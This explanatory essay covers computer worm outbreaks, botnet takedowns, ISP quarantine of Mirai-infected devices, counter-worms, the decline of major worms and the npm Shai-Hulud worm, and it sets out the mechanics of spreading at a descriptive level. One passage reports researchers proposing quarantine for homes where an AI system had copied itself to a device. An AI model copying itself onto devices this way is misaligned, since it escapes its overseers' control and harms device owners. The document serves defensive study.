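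Defenders did little to contain NotPetya. It mostly stayed within the networks it had entered, because it did not attack random internet addresses as WannaCry did. It spread beyond Ukraine through companies such as Maersk, whose networks crossed the border.

### How much damage did they do?

| | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| **Way into a network** | Exploit sent to random addresses | Update to Ukrainian accounting software |
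| **Spread within a network** | The same exploit | Exploits and stolen login details |
| **Effect of the patch** | Kept the worm out | Closed only some of the routes |
| **Main limit on its spread** | Registration of a domain name | Its own design |
| **Machines damaged** | About 230,000 | About 664,000 |
| **Estimated cost** | $1 billion to $4 billion | About $10 billion |

The last two rows come from Halstead and Righetti, who offer their cost estimates only as orders of magnitude. The NotPetya number originally came from one anonymous expert at a Ukrainian security company.

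Crosignani and colleagues (2023) added up the NotPetya losses reported by eight firms outside Ukraine and got $1.8 billion. They then compared those firms' customers with similar companies that had not depended on them, and found a further $7.3 billion in lost revenue. These figures could overstate the damage, because some of the missing sales went to competitors or took place later. They could also understate it, because they leave out governments and all Ukrainian companies, and about three quarters of the infections were in Ukraine. Another calculation, based on the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that the attack cost 0.5 percent of the country's economic output, gives only $2.6 billion worldwide.

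The evidence on WannaCry's cost is weaker. Halstead and Righetti's upper figure of $4 billion assumes that each WannaCry infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection. They have little confidence in their lower figure of $1 billion, which is scaled up from a 2019 estimate that the attack cost English hospitals about £6 million. In 2018, the health department had put the cost to the NHS at £92 million. If the NHS's losses were typical of the whole economy, the £6 million and £92 million estimates would imply worldwide losses of between $4.4 billion and $68 billion.

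If the main figures of $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya are right, NotPetya damaged almost three times as many machines and cost about three and a half times as much per machine. The higher cost per machine is plausible because NotPetya made the whole disk unusable, while WannaCry mainly encrypted data files, which people could sometimes recover.

### How bad could it have been?

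Halstead and Righetti also estimate what worst-case versions of the two attacks would have cost in 2017. These versions would have had no accidental kill switch, would not have been limited to networks with a link to Ukraine, and might have exploited a flaw that had no patch.

| Method | Estimated damage |
|---|---|
| WannaCry keeps doubling for 2 to 13 more hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion |
| The whole world loses 0.5 percent of its output, as Ukraine reportedly did | $408 billion |
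| The worm destroys 5 percent of the world's computers, at $500 each | $25 billion |
| Scenarios by the insurance market Lloyd's for a similar worm | $85 billion to $193 billion |

The trillions come from assuming that infections would have kept doubling every 1.2 hours until they reached all of the roughly 400 million Windows machines that lacked built-in protection. The growth equation used for Code Red accounts for machines that are already infected, and under it the worm would have reached only about half of those 400 million in that time, even if nobody had responded. The doubling time also cannot describe the whole outbreak, because at that rate one infected machine would have become fewer than 60 in seven hours, not 230,000. The worm must have started from many machines or spread faster at first.

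The lowest estimate appears to be miscalculated, because 5 percent of two billion computers at $500 each is $50 billion, not $25 billion. It also leaves out lost business, which is usually the larger cost. In the Lloyd's scenarios, the worm arrives by email and infects tens of millions of machines.

Halstead and Righetti settle on about $100 billion. They give less weight to the higher estimates because people would have disconnected and patched machines as the attack went on, and because costs do not rise in proportion to infections. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have to stop work, so losing the rest adds less to the cost. The $100 billion is a judgment about 2017. For a worm today, they use a range of $10 billion to $150 billion because Windows and security software have improved.

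### Skill or luck?

Mackenzie calls the registration a "lucky break". Kryptos Logic says it "was no accident", and Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) argues that somebody was bound to register the name, since researchers look for such names all the time. These views are compatible, because Hutchins found the name through skilled routine work, and registering it stopped the worm because the worm's creators had made a mistake. Somebody else would probably have registered it later, but if infections were doubling every 1.2 hours, a one-hour delay would have meant almost 80 percent more encrypted machines.

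The timing also helped, because the attack began on a Friday and most family doctors' practices were closed for the weekend. By Sunday evening, 44 percent of practices in England had the patches they needed. By then Microsoft had also released an unplanned patch for Windows XP.

WannaCry's creators all but abandoned it, according to Kryptos Logic, and never released a corrected version. Other people released copies with new domain names in the check, and researchers registered those names before the copies could spread far. A version without a working check appeared on May 14, and registering names could not stop it. It encrypted no files only because its archive was broken.

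## Can defenders clean infected machines at scale?

Defenders contained WannaCry and Conficker by registering WannaCry's domain name and Conficker's lists of domain names, but the worms stayed on the infected machines. To clean a million computers, defenders have to either get a million owners to act, most of whom don't know their computers are infected, or clean the machines without the owners' help. They have tried ordering malware to delete itself, breaking up botnets that have no central server, cutting customers off from the internet until they clean their devices, and releasing worms that remove other worms.

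### Ordering malware to delete itself

Emotet spread by email, and its operators let other criminals install malware on the computers it infected. In January 2021, police in several countries took control of its servers. According to the Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, investigators found the addresses of about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected since April 2020.

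Infected computers regularly fetched updates from these servers. The police replaced the next update with a file of their own, which cut each computer off from Emotet's operators. They later used the same channel to send a scheduled uninstaller. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that it was set to run at 1 p.m. on April 25, by each computer's own clock, and SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* puts the number of computers at roughly one million. The German police said they needed to identify the affected systems first, to secure evidence and to let owners clean them thoroughly. The police files did not remove other malware that Emotet had installed, so a ransomware gang could still have access to a company's network after Emotet was gone.

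Emotet returned in November 2021, when computers infected with another botnet, TrickBot, began downloading a new version. The cleanup had forced Emotet's operators, most of whom were still free, to start again. By March 2022, Black Lotus Labs, the research group of the network company Lumen, counted about 130,000 infected machines, less than a tenth of the earlier figure.

The FBI did much the same to Qakbot in August 2023. It redirected the botnet's traffic to its own servers, which told infected computers to download an uninstaller. The FBI had identified more than 700,000 infected computers, including over 200,000 in the United States. It announced no arrests, and in December Microsoft saw emails spreading a new version. *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that police named the password-stealing program StealC among their targets in June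 2026, and *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) reports that they named it again in November. Either its operators rebuilt it within five months or the first operation missed part of it.

### A worm whose operators had left

US prosecutors attribute one version of PlugX to hackers paid by the Chinese government. Its operators had apparently stopped using it, but it kept spreading because it copies itself to USB drives and from there to other computers. All copies connected to a single IP address. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over that address for seven dollars and set up a sinkhole there. Between 90,000 and 100,000 IP addresses connected to it every day, and about 2.5 million connected within six months. Engadget's *DoJ remotely cleaned thousands of computers infected with Chinese malware* reports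 that the malware was found in more than 170 countries.

PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, and it accepted commands from whatever server answered at that address. Sekoia could therefore have cleaned infected computers around the world remotely. It left the decision to each country's authorities because it would have been changing other people's computers. It also described a more thorough method that would clean any USB drive plugged into the computer at the time, but this meant altering files on the drive, where the worm had moved the owner's documents to a hidden folder. Neither method could reach an unplugged drive or a computer with no internet connection.

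French police began sending the command in July 2024. The FBI tested it to make sure it affected nothing else on the computer, and obtained the first of nine warrants that August. By the time the last warrant expired on January 3, 2025, the Justice Department counted about 4,258 cleaned computers and networks in the United States. Sekoia later reported that the wider campaign had sent about 59,000 deletion commands to some 5,500 addresses in ten countries, or more than ten per address. Some of these probably went to computers reinfected from USB drives, and others to different computers behind the same address.

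Emotet, Qakbot and PlugX all ran commands from whoever controlled their servers, and none could detect that someone else had taken control. But even malware without any intelligence can reject forged commands by checking their signatures, as Conficker did. The version of Emotet that returned in November 2021 also checked signatures on the data its servers sent. Police may find the signing key on a server they seize, unless the operator keeps it elsewhere.

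### Botnets without a central server

In a peer-to-peer botnet, each infected machine keeps a list of other infected machines, its peers. It periodically contacts some of them to check for newer orders and exchange addresses. The operator sends a signed order to a few machines, and the rest get it from one another. The botnet keeps working if defenders seize any one machine.

This design is vulnerable because a machine has to accept addresses from unknown machines to keep its list up to date. Defenders can write a program that uses the botnet's protocol and joins as a peer. The program can then collect other members' addresses, or it can hand out sinkhole addresses until the real peers have dropped off the lists, which researchers call poisoning.

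In *P2PWNED* (2013), Rossow and colleagues measured how well eleven such botnets, all active at the time, resisted both. Asking one machine after another for its list of peers gave far too low a count, because 60 to 87 percent of the infected machines, depending on the botnet, sat behind home routers or firewalls and could not accept incoming connections. When the researchers planted their own machines in the network and waited for others to contact them, they found that some botnets had more than a million members.

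The researchers also tested attacks on the botnets and found large differences in how well they resisted. GameOver Zeus accepted only one peer from each block of 4,096 neighboring addresses, so defenders could not fill a bot's peer list with machines from one data center. Sality gave priority to peers that had answered reliably for a long time, so a newly planted machine had little influence. These rules are fixed code, written by people who had thought about what defenders would do.

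Defenders also have to poison almost every entry in the infected machines' address lists. Suppose each list has 50 addresses and defenders have replaced 90 percent of all entries, chosen at random, with false ones. A machine is cut off only if all 50 of its entries are false, which has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. The other 99.5 percent of machines can still receive orders. If defenders replace 99 percent of the entries, about 39 percent of machines can still receive orders, and they may pass real addresses back to the rest.

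GameOver Zeus stole bank passwords from between 500,000 and one million computers, and the FBI estimated the losses at over $100 million. Security researchers had tried to break up the botnet before, but its operators repaired it. In an operation that began on May 30, 2014, the FBI, police in about ten countries, and several companies and universities did three things at once. They poisoned the infected machines' peer lists, seized the servers through which the operators gave orders, and took over the botnet's fallback, a domain generation algorithm that produced 1,000 names a week. A US court ordered registries to redirect those names. The court had no power over the Russian registry, so it ordered American internet providers to block the names under .ru.

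The operators could have countered any one of these moves, given a few days. But they had to send new instructions through the botnet, and its machines were no longer receiving their commands and kept exchanging addresses with the sinkholes.

The defenders contained GameOver Zeus but could not make it delete itself, because it also accepted only signed commands. They published free removal tools and gave internet providers lists of infected customers. About six weeks later, the Justice Department reported that the number of infected computers had fallen by 31 percent. The alleged leader, Evgeniy Bogachev, stayed in Russia, and in July somebody released a version without the peer-to-peer network. Sality was still active in 2026.

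### Mirai

Removal tools are little use on the kind of device Mirai infected, such as a security camera, which has no screen and runs no antivirus software. An infected device searched random internet addresses for others that allowed remote logins, then tried factory usernames and passwords from a list of 62 combinations. When one worked, the device sent the address and login details to the operator's server, and a separate program logged in and installed Mirai.

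Antonakakis and colleagues traced Mirai's growth in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017). The worm appeared on August 1, 2016, and infected about 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, at first doubling every 75 minutes. The botnet then held at 200,000 to 300,000 devices for some months and peaked at around 600,000 in late November. In October its traffic overwhelmed Dyn, a company that ran part of the domain name system, and many people in the United States could not reach sites such as Twitter and Netflix for hours. By then Mirai's creators had published the source code, and other criminals were building their own versions.

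The owner of an infected camera usually notices nothing, and defenders who see its IP address don't know whose camera it is, but the internet provider does. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) found that more than 87 percent of the addresses with Mirai belonged to consumer broadband providers, and tested what one of these providers could do about the infections.

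### The quarantine experiment

The provider, a European company with several million customers, already had a "walled garden" for customers with infected computers. A customer placed in it could reach only 41 websites, including those of webmail services, banks and antivirus companies. Any other address led to a page that explained the infection and how to remove it. Customers could leave by filling in a form about what they had done to clean their computers or by asking the staff for help. After 30 days the provider released them even if they had done neither.

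Between November 2017 and April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 123 customers with Mirai infections to one of three groups. For ethical reasons, they delayed notifying the third group by only 14 days. They counted a customer as clean if the researchers' records of Mirai's scanning showed no sign of the customer's connection at the end of the 14 days or in the 21 days after.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
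|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantined and emailed | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Emailed only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Not notified | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Quarantine clearly helped, but the groups were so small that the real gain over doing nothing could be from about 3 to 33 percentage points. Email made no detectable difference. Only half of the 16 customers interviewed from the email group remembered getting the message.

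The quarantined customers did well even though many misunderstood the problem. About a third told the provider they had run a virus scanner on their computer, which does not clean an infected camera. But around 40 percent also unplugged a device, which is effective.

### Why did so many recover without help?

Mirai ran only in a device's working memory, so switching the device off removed it, and people turn off printers and unplug storage drives for reasons unrelated to infection. In the group that received no notice, about 37 percent of infections were seen only once or twice and were gone within an hour. In the provider's business network, where more devices run around the clock, only 55 to 58 percent recovered without notice (Çetin and colleagues give both figures), and the median infection lasted 198 hours.

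However, a restart does not change the factory password. The researchers infected seven devices in their laboratory, restarted them and reconnected them to the internet. Mirai reinfected six of them, in an average of 2 to 47 minutes depending on the device. The seventh, a camera, was not reinfected because it blocked all logins for half an hour after each wrong password.

It is surprising, then, that most customers were not reinfected almost at once. Of 97 customers the provider had quarantined in an earlier phase, only 5 showed signs of Mirai in the following five months. Some may have left the device unplugged, or reset their router in a way that hid the device from the internet, but that can't explain the customers who stayed clean for three weeks without having received a notice. Çetin and colleagues considered several explanations and found none satisfactory.

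The experiment is better evidence about cleanup than about stopping an outbreak. Quarantine contains a device immediately, but only after somebody has reported it. The provider relied on a daily list from Shadowserver that included only about a tenth of the infected addresses the researchers saw through a network telescope. At Mirai's early growth rate, the number of infected devices would have doubled 19 times in the day before the first list arrived.

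Providers have little reason to pay for quarantine, since the attacks mostly hurt others. Four of the 40 quarantined customers complained that they could not work, and one threatened to cancel the contract. In *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware*, Noroozian also describes quarantine as effective but costly, and points out that many infected devices are the providers' own routers. Providers can often update these remotely.

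In October 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic cited the 92 and 74 percent figures to support quarantining homes where an AI system had copied itself to a device, NDTV reported. Both figures come from malware that a restart removes, and Çetin and colleagues expected them to fall once such malware could survive a restart.

### Kimwolf and devices that nobody can clean

People are still building on Mirai's source code. In October 2025 somebody used Aisuru, a botnet of cameras and routers, to start a variant called Kimwolf, which mostly infected cheap Android TV boxes. Home routers normally block outside connections, which had protected many such devices. But some homes had a device whose software rented out the home's internet connection to strangers. Kimwolf's operators rented these connections and used them to reach other devices on the same network.

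The security company Synthient published the weakness on January 2, 2026. This slowed Kimwolf somewhat, according to Krebs on Security (2026), but several other botnets then copied the method. On March 19, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Kimwolf, Aisuru and two other botnets, which together had infected over three million devices. Clubic's *Kimwolf* attributes about two million of these to Kimwolf, while Help Net Security's *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation* (2026) puts the number at "more than one million". In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man whom US prosecutors accuse of running Kimwolf, according to Krebs on Security's *Alleged Kimwolf Botmaster ‘Dort’ Arrested, Charged in U.S. and Canada* (2026).

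The Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) describes the seizure of domain names and servers to prevent new infections and attacks. It mentions no attempt to clean the devices or fix the weakness that let them be infected, so another operator could probably infect them again.

Some devices arrive infected. On November 2, 2026, Google announced that it had shut down the servers behind XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* accuses the manufacturer, Videostrong, of building the malware into the boxes and selling access to criminals. Restarting the box doesn't help. Deleting the malware doesn't either, because it reinstalls itself from a protected part of the storage, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind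 it* (2026). Synthient, quoted in Cybernews' *Certified Android TV maker Videostrong backdoored its own devices*, advised owners to get rid of the box.

Google also targeted the servers of other malware that Videostrong's customers had installed, and estimated that this cut off at least 10 million more devices. It expects to have to keep doing this, because the people who infect devices and the people who rent them out can find new partners.

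### Worms that remove worms

The Blaster worm began infecting Windows computers on August 11, 2003. A week later another worm, Welchia, began spreading through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch, restarted the computer and searched for other computers to infect. Its author programmed it to delete itself in 2004.

A defensive worm can reach computers whose owners ignore every warning, and it spreads as fast as the worm it targets, but it starts late. Suppose that each copy of either worm finds unprotected machines at the same rate, and that neither worm can enter a machine the other has reached. The two then grow by the same percentage, so the ratio between them never changes. If the first worm has 1,000 machines when defenders release the second on ten, the second will end up with about 1 percent of the total.

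Welchia could also enter machines that Blaster had already infected, because Blaster left the flaw open. Such a worm can in principle replace the first one everywhere, but it would need about as long to spread as the first worm did. Against Slammer, it would also have added traffic to networks that were already failing.

Before attacking an address, Welchia sent a short message to check whether anything was there, and thousands of copies doing this clogged whole networks. The worm disrupted the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network and Air Canada's check-in system, and the State Department had to shut down the computers it used for checking visa applicants. Welchia could also patch only a few language versions of Windows. On the others, it removed Blaster but left the flaw open.

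Hajime appeared in October 2016 and competed with Mirai for the same devices. Once on a device, it blocked the channels that Mirai and similar malware used to get in. It occasionally displayed a message from its author, who claimed to be "just a white hat, securing some systems". In April 2017 Kaspersky counted almost 300,000 devices with Hajime. It had no code for attacking websites, but its author could have added some at any time through its peer-to-peer network. Like Mirai, it disappeared when somebody restarted the device, and so did the blocks. Some of the customers who seemed to stay clean in the quarantine experiment may have had devices with Hajime, since the researchers recognized infections partly by a peculiarity of Mirai's scanning, but nobody has tested this.

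BrickerBot destroyed devices to keep them out of botnets. It logged in with factory passwords, as Mirai did, and overwrote the device's storage so that it would never work again. For an owner, a dead router is usually worse than an infected one that still works. BrickerBot didn't copy itself to its victims, so it wasn't strictly a worm. Its author, who used the name Janit0r, called the project "Internet Chemotherapy" and claimed to have destroyed more than ten million devices by the time he announced his retirement in December 2017, though nobody has confirmed the number.

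### Bontchev's objections

The Bulgarian virus researcher Vesselin Bontchev had collected the arguments against such programs in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* (1994). He was answering Cohen, among others. Cohen thought viruses could do useful work and had described one that compressed programs to save disk space.

Several of Bontchev's objections are technical. An author can't control a virus after releasing it, or recall a mistake in it. The virus uses computing time and storage without the owner's permission, and it will reach systems that its author never tested. Antivirus programs would have to tell good viruses from bad ones, or alarm users about both. Most of these problems occurred with Welchia nine years later.

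Better engineering can address some of these points. A worm could require permission from its author's server before making each copy, and it could limit how fast it scans. It could accept corrections signed by its author, or have an emergency stop like Shoch and Hupp's. But Hajime had signed updates too, and they let a stranger install anything on someone's camera.

Bontchev also argued that a program that doesn't copy itself can do anything useful that a virus can, and do it more safely. An administrator who wants to patch a thousand computers can send the patch from a central server, record which computers have it, and stop if the first ten crash. This is his best argument where such a server exists, but it is weaker for an unpatched camera whose manufacturer has gone out of business, because nobody has a way to reach it without a self-copying program.

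Bontchev's remaining objections are that a virus changes somebody's computer without permission, which may be illegal and may void the warranty or support contract, that attackers could pass off harmful viruses as helpful ones, and that users lose trust in their computers when they find that programs alter themselves. He accepted that a self-copying program could avoid these problems if it went only to machines whose owners had invited it. But it would then lose the one advantage of a counter-worm, which is that it reaches owners who don't respond.

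### Whose permission does a defender need?

Owners can let someone else clean their computers, and a provider can cut off a customer if the contract allows it. Without consent, the law in most countries treats a helpful intruder much like any other. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to damage one by sending it code, with no exception for good intentions, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act is similar. Welchia's author would have had no defense in either country, and neither would a company that sent PlugX's delete command without official backing.

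Police can get a warrant to clean infected computers. Until December 2016, US judges could generally authorize searches only in their own district, which made little sense for a botnet that could span many. A rule change then let a single judge cover infected computers in five or more districts, and the FBI has since used such warrants to find and delete malware. The warrants apply only inside the United States, so the FBI could clean infected computers there but not the ones Sekoia could see in other countries.

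The rules require reasonable efforts to notify owners, though a judge can allow the notice to come later. In the PlugX case, the FBI told nobody beforehand. TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers* reports the FBI's reason: the hackers might have made changes if they had heard about the plan. Internet providers notified the owners afterward, so the owners had no chance to refuse or to save evidence of what the hackers had taken.

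Japan allowed much less. In 2018 it changed its law so that a national research institute could try factory passwords on devices across the country. If a password works, the institute does not change it but tells the internet provider, which tells the owner.

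## Why did major worms become rare after 2005?

Large worm outbreaks became much less common even though few defenders had permission to clean other people's computers and many infected machines stayed infected for years. Halstead and Righetti count 17 major worm attacks between 1998 and 2023, 13 of them before the end of 2004.

### How good is the record?

The list comes from Tom Johansmeyer, an insurance specialist who collects public estimates of what cyberattacks have cost. In an article for War on the Rocks, he included events that affected a "significant number" of companies and cost at least $800 million in 2023 dollars. Halstead and Righetti, who corresponded with him, say that more than 10 companies would plausibly count as significant and more than 25 definitely would. Johansmeyer found 21 such events, 17 of them worms.

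| Period | Worms that spread only by email | Worms that could spread without a click | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2004 | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| 2005–2016 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2017 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2018–2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the early worms therefore needed somebody to open an attachment or click a link.

The damage figures behind the list are unreliable. At a congressional hearing in November 2003, estimates for the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion, and the figure in Johansmeyer's dataset is $65 billion. Where sources disagree, he uses the highest estimate, because he wants to show that even the high estimates are lower than many people fear. In one of his sources, the cost of the Melissa worm is more than $1 billion, but the figure in the plea agreement of the worm's author is more than $80 million.

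Inflated estimates could make the decline look steeper than it was by pushing early worms over the $800 million line. Halstead and Righetti say they found no reason to think the exaggeration changed over time, but their appendix suggests one. It traces many of the largest early figures to a single security company, Mi2g, whose data imply that damage from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003. A survey of American organizations showed a 1.6-fold increase over the same years.

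The list also omits Blaster, which spread widely in 2003, and Mirai. But the decline shows up in infection counts as well as dollar figures. At least eight of the 13 early worms reportedly reached half a million machines or more, and only three worms on the list did so after 2004: Storm, Conficker and NotPetya.

Costly cyberattacks in general have continued. Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, counts 24 major events since 1998. The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* reports that such events have become more frequent but less costly on average.

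### Protections that were on by default

In August 2004 Microsoft released Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, a free update that turned on the built-in firewall. The firewall blocked unsolicited incoming messages, so a worm like the one at the dentist's office could not deliver its exploit. Windows XP had included a firewall since 2001, but users had to turn it on themselves.

Home routers had a similar effect by accident. They use address translation, which lets several computers share one internet address. When an unexpected message arrives from outside, the router has no record of which computer should get it and normally discards it.

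Microsoft also began releasing patches on a regular schedule in 2003, explicitly in response to worms, and made automatic updates the default for Windows XP in 2004. Halstead and Righetti cite figures showing that the share of up-to-date users rose from 5 to 90 percent. Prompt updates mattered because worm authors mostly used flaws that already had patches. Blaster appeared 26 days after the patch for the flaw it used, and Sasser, in 2004, appeared after 17 days.

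None of these protections was complete, but their effects multiply. Suppose a worm as fast as Slammer attacked 75,000 home computers. In the growth equation, K is proportional to the number of machines the worm can infect, so each protection both slows the worm and shrinks the outbreak:

| Protection | Machines the worm can infect | Doubling time at first | Time until half have the worm |
|---|---|---|---|
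| None | 75,000 | 8.5 seconds | 2.3 minutes |
| 90 percent have the patch | 7,500 | 85 seconds | 18 minutes |
| Firewalls or routers also shield three quarters of the rest | 1,875 | 5.7 minutes | 1 hour |

The real gain would be smaller, because people who don't install patches are probably also less likely to have a working firewall. Firewalls also did little to stop a worm once it was inside an office network, where computers accept connections from one another to share files. Conficker still infected millions of machines four years after Service Pack 2.

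Email filters could have stopped the worms that got past firewalls because users let them in. Suppose each infected computer mails 200 people and 2 percent of them open the attachment. Each infected computer then infects four more, and a filter that blocks more than three quarters of the messages pushes the worm below the epidemic threshold of one new infection per infected computer. Microsoft's 2003 filter caught over 90 percent of spam by 2004, according to Halstead and Righetti, and Google claims that its own filter catches more than 99.9 percent. A new worm is harder to recognize than ordinary spam, but mail programs also began refusing attachments that could run as programs, regardless of their contents.

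All of this happened within about two years, so the dates don't show which protection mattered most. The types of worm are better evidence. Filtering is the most likely reason email worms declined, while firewalls, routers and patches made it harder for worms like Slammer and Sasser to spread.

### Monoculture and artificial diversity

In September 2003 Dan Geer and six other security experts gave a different explanation in *CyberInsecurity*. Over 90 percent of personal computers ran Windows, so one flaw could expose nearly all of them to one worm. They compared this monoculture to a field planted with a single crop, and wanted governments to require more variety of software in important industries. An industry group that included competitors of Microsoft published the report, and Geer lost his job at a security company that worked for Microsoft.

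The growth equation supports the basic argument, but it also shows that slowing worms enough would take a lot of variety. If two operating systems each ran on half of all computers, a worm for one of them would spread half as fast and could infect half as many machines. Slammer would have doubled every 17 seconds instead of 8.5, which is still too fast for anyone to respond. Holding a worm to 1 percent of computers would take about a hundred equally common systems, and people would have to write, patch and support all of them. Rare software isn't safe either, since Witty infected most of a population of only 12,000 machines.

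An attacker can also put two exploits in one worm, and different operating systems often share components with the same flaws. A second system may even increase a company's risk of a targeted break-in, because it gives the intruder another set of flaws to try.

Monoculture also can't explain why worms declined, because Windows kept more than 90 percent of the desktop market for about another decade. Monoculture even helped defenders in one respect, since one company could turn on a firewall for most of the world's personal computers with a single update.

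Stephanie Forrest, Anil Somayaji and David Ackley had proposed an easier kind of variety in *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (1997). Computers could run the same software but differ in details that exploits rely on and users never see. The exploit at the dentist's office, for example, has to give the file-sharing program the memory address of the attacker's instructions. If that address differs between computers, an exploit that works on one will usually crash the program on another. The researchers modified a compiler to add random amounts of empty space to a program's working memory, and this stopped a known attack on a Linux program.

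Operating systems later adopted the idea as *address space layout randomization*. Windows Vista, released to consumers in 2007, loaded its system components at one of 256 possible positions, chosen each time the computer started. If the worm in the table had to guess the position again on every attempt, and the program restarted after each wrong guess, its doubling time would rise from 5.7 minutes to about a day. Each infected computer would take 35 hours on average to infect another, so technicians could stop the outbreak by cleaning machines faster than that.

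Attackers can get around randomization by guessing a program's layout or by using a second flaw that reveals it. In 2004 Hovav Shacham and colleagues used guessing to break a version with 65,536 positions in an average of 216 seconds, because the web server they attacked kept the same layout after each crash. Neither method requires an intelligent worm, since the worm's author can write the steps in advance, but the author needs more skill and often more flaws to exploit.

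Another protection in Service Pack 2 marked parts of memory as data, so that the processor would not run instructions placed there. Attackers learned to get around this too, by stringing together pieces of code already in the program. Each protection made exploits harder to write.

### The shortage of exploits

Halstead and Righetti argue that the main obstacle to creating a destructive worm today is the need for what they call an elite exploit. Such an exploit needs no action by the victim, runs the attacker's code with administrator privileges or higher, and works on software used on more than ten million systems.

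Halstead and Righetti draw part of their evidence from the price of exploits. Brokers who supply governments offer $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit. If individual hackers could produce such exploits, the supply would be large and the price would collapse. Prices have also been rising faster than inflation, though Halstead and Righetti note that this may partly reflect greater profits from using exploits.

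Major worms also seem to take more work to develop than they once did. The NSA reportedly spent nearly a year on EternalBlue, an exploit that leaked in 2017. Assuming one to five people worked on it, Halstead and Righetti estimate that it cost roughly $180,000 to $910,000. They cite a Google report to suggest that an attacker would now probably have to chain together three or four exploits to get the same result as EternalBlue alone. Another study they cite estimates that ILOVEYOU, an email worm that reportedly infected about 50 million computers in 2000, took one person two weeks to develop.

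They also looked for elite exploits in a Google database of previously unknown flaws that attackers had used. They found about four from 2020 to 2024 and about five in 2025. The developers were the United States and its allies, companies that sell spyware to governments, and one well-known independent researcher. An AI model did this analysis, and no outsider has checked it. The database also omits exploits that nobody has detected.

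The 2017 public leak comes closest to an experiment. Within about two months, two states had used the leaked exploits in WannaCry and NotPetya, the only major worms on the list since 2009. An unknown programmer also released EternalRocks, a worm that used seven of the leaked tools but had no destructive payload, then shut it down within weeks, after it attracted publicity.

This is good evidence that exploits were scarce, but it has two possible explanations. North Korea and Russia may have been unable to write such exploits, or they may have had some and saved them for spying, since using one in a worm reveals it to everyone. They lost nothing by using an exploit that had already leaked. Halstead and Righetti don't choose between these explanations, but think Russia probably could have written its own exploits.

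The leak also shows that an exploit isn't enough to make a major worm. Halstead and Righetti estimate that there are about a million hobbyist hackers, yet none turned the leaked tools into a major worm before most computers had the patch. The pilot survey behind their report also suggests that the remaining work is hard for amateurs. The median forecaster gave an individual professional hacker a 7 percent chance of completing it within a year, and the median expert gave zero, though only four experts answered that round.

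A shortage of elite exploits also can't explain the whole decline, because only five of the 17 worms used one, by Halstead and Righetti's classification. Most early authors didn't need one because they could rely on people opening attachments, or on exposed servers. Once filters, firewalls and updates had closed most of those easier routes, worm authors needed exploits that few people could write.

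The shortage limited what human attackers could do, whereas many other defenses worked because the worm could not adapt after its release. The shortage would therefore ease if AI made exploits easier to write, even if the worms stayed as simple.

### Did criminals lose interest?

Criminals had their own reasons to avoid large outbreaks. A worm that infects hospitals and government offices around the world attracts far more police attention than a quiet botnet or an attack on one company. It may also hit computers in the country that shelters its authors. Halstead and Righetti cite the journalist Mark Bowden's account that the Conficker botnet had become "too hot to use".

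Worms are also a poor way to collect ransoms, since the criminals may have to negotiate with thousands of victims who can each pay only a little. WannaCry's bitcoin addresses received about $250,000. North Korean hackers who chose their targets stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange.

These incentives explain the behavior of organized groups better than that of hobbyists. Halstead and Righetti think the people who wrote ILOVEYOU and Sasser may have wanted to prove their skill or cause destruction, and a better market for botnets gave such people no reason to stop. They consider it almost certain that, among so many hobbyists, at least one would release a destructive worm in a given year if they could. The absence of major worms from hobbyists therefore suggests that they lost the ability to make them.

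The question is less settled for criminal groups. Halstead and Righetti estimate a 4 percent chance that at least one experienced group would be willing in a given year, while the median estimates in their survey were 60 percent among experts and 90 percent among forecasters. If the forecasters are right, the shortage of exploits has held back many more people than fear of arrest has.

### Worms in software packages

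In September 2025 a worm that needed no sophisticated exploit began spreading through npm, a public registry where programmers download ready-made pieces of JavaScript code called packages. Most programs use packages that depend on other packages, so a developer who installs one package may receive code from dozens of strangers.

The worm, called Shai-Hulud after the giant sandworms in the novel *Dune*, began with an email disguised as a security alert from npm, according to Trend Micro. It tricked a developer into revealing login details. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* describes how the worm then copied itself:

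1. It searches an infected computer for a publishing token, a digital key that lets a developer release new versions of packages.
2. It lists every package that the token can change.
3. It adds its own code to those packages and publishes them as new versions.
4. When another developer installs one of them, the worm starts again on that computer.

It also posted the stolen passwords and keys publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. Krebs on Security (2025) counted at least 187 infected packages on September 16. A week later, CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, reported more than 500, while CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) reported more than 180 the same day.

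The protections that had held back earlier worms did little here. A firewall lets the package in because the developer's computer requested it. The worm doesn't overflow any memory, so randomizing the memory layout makes no difference. Installing updates promptly helps the worm spread, as it had helped NotPetya.

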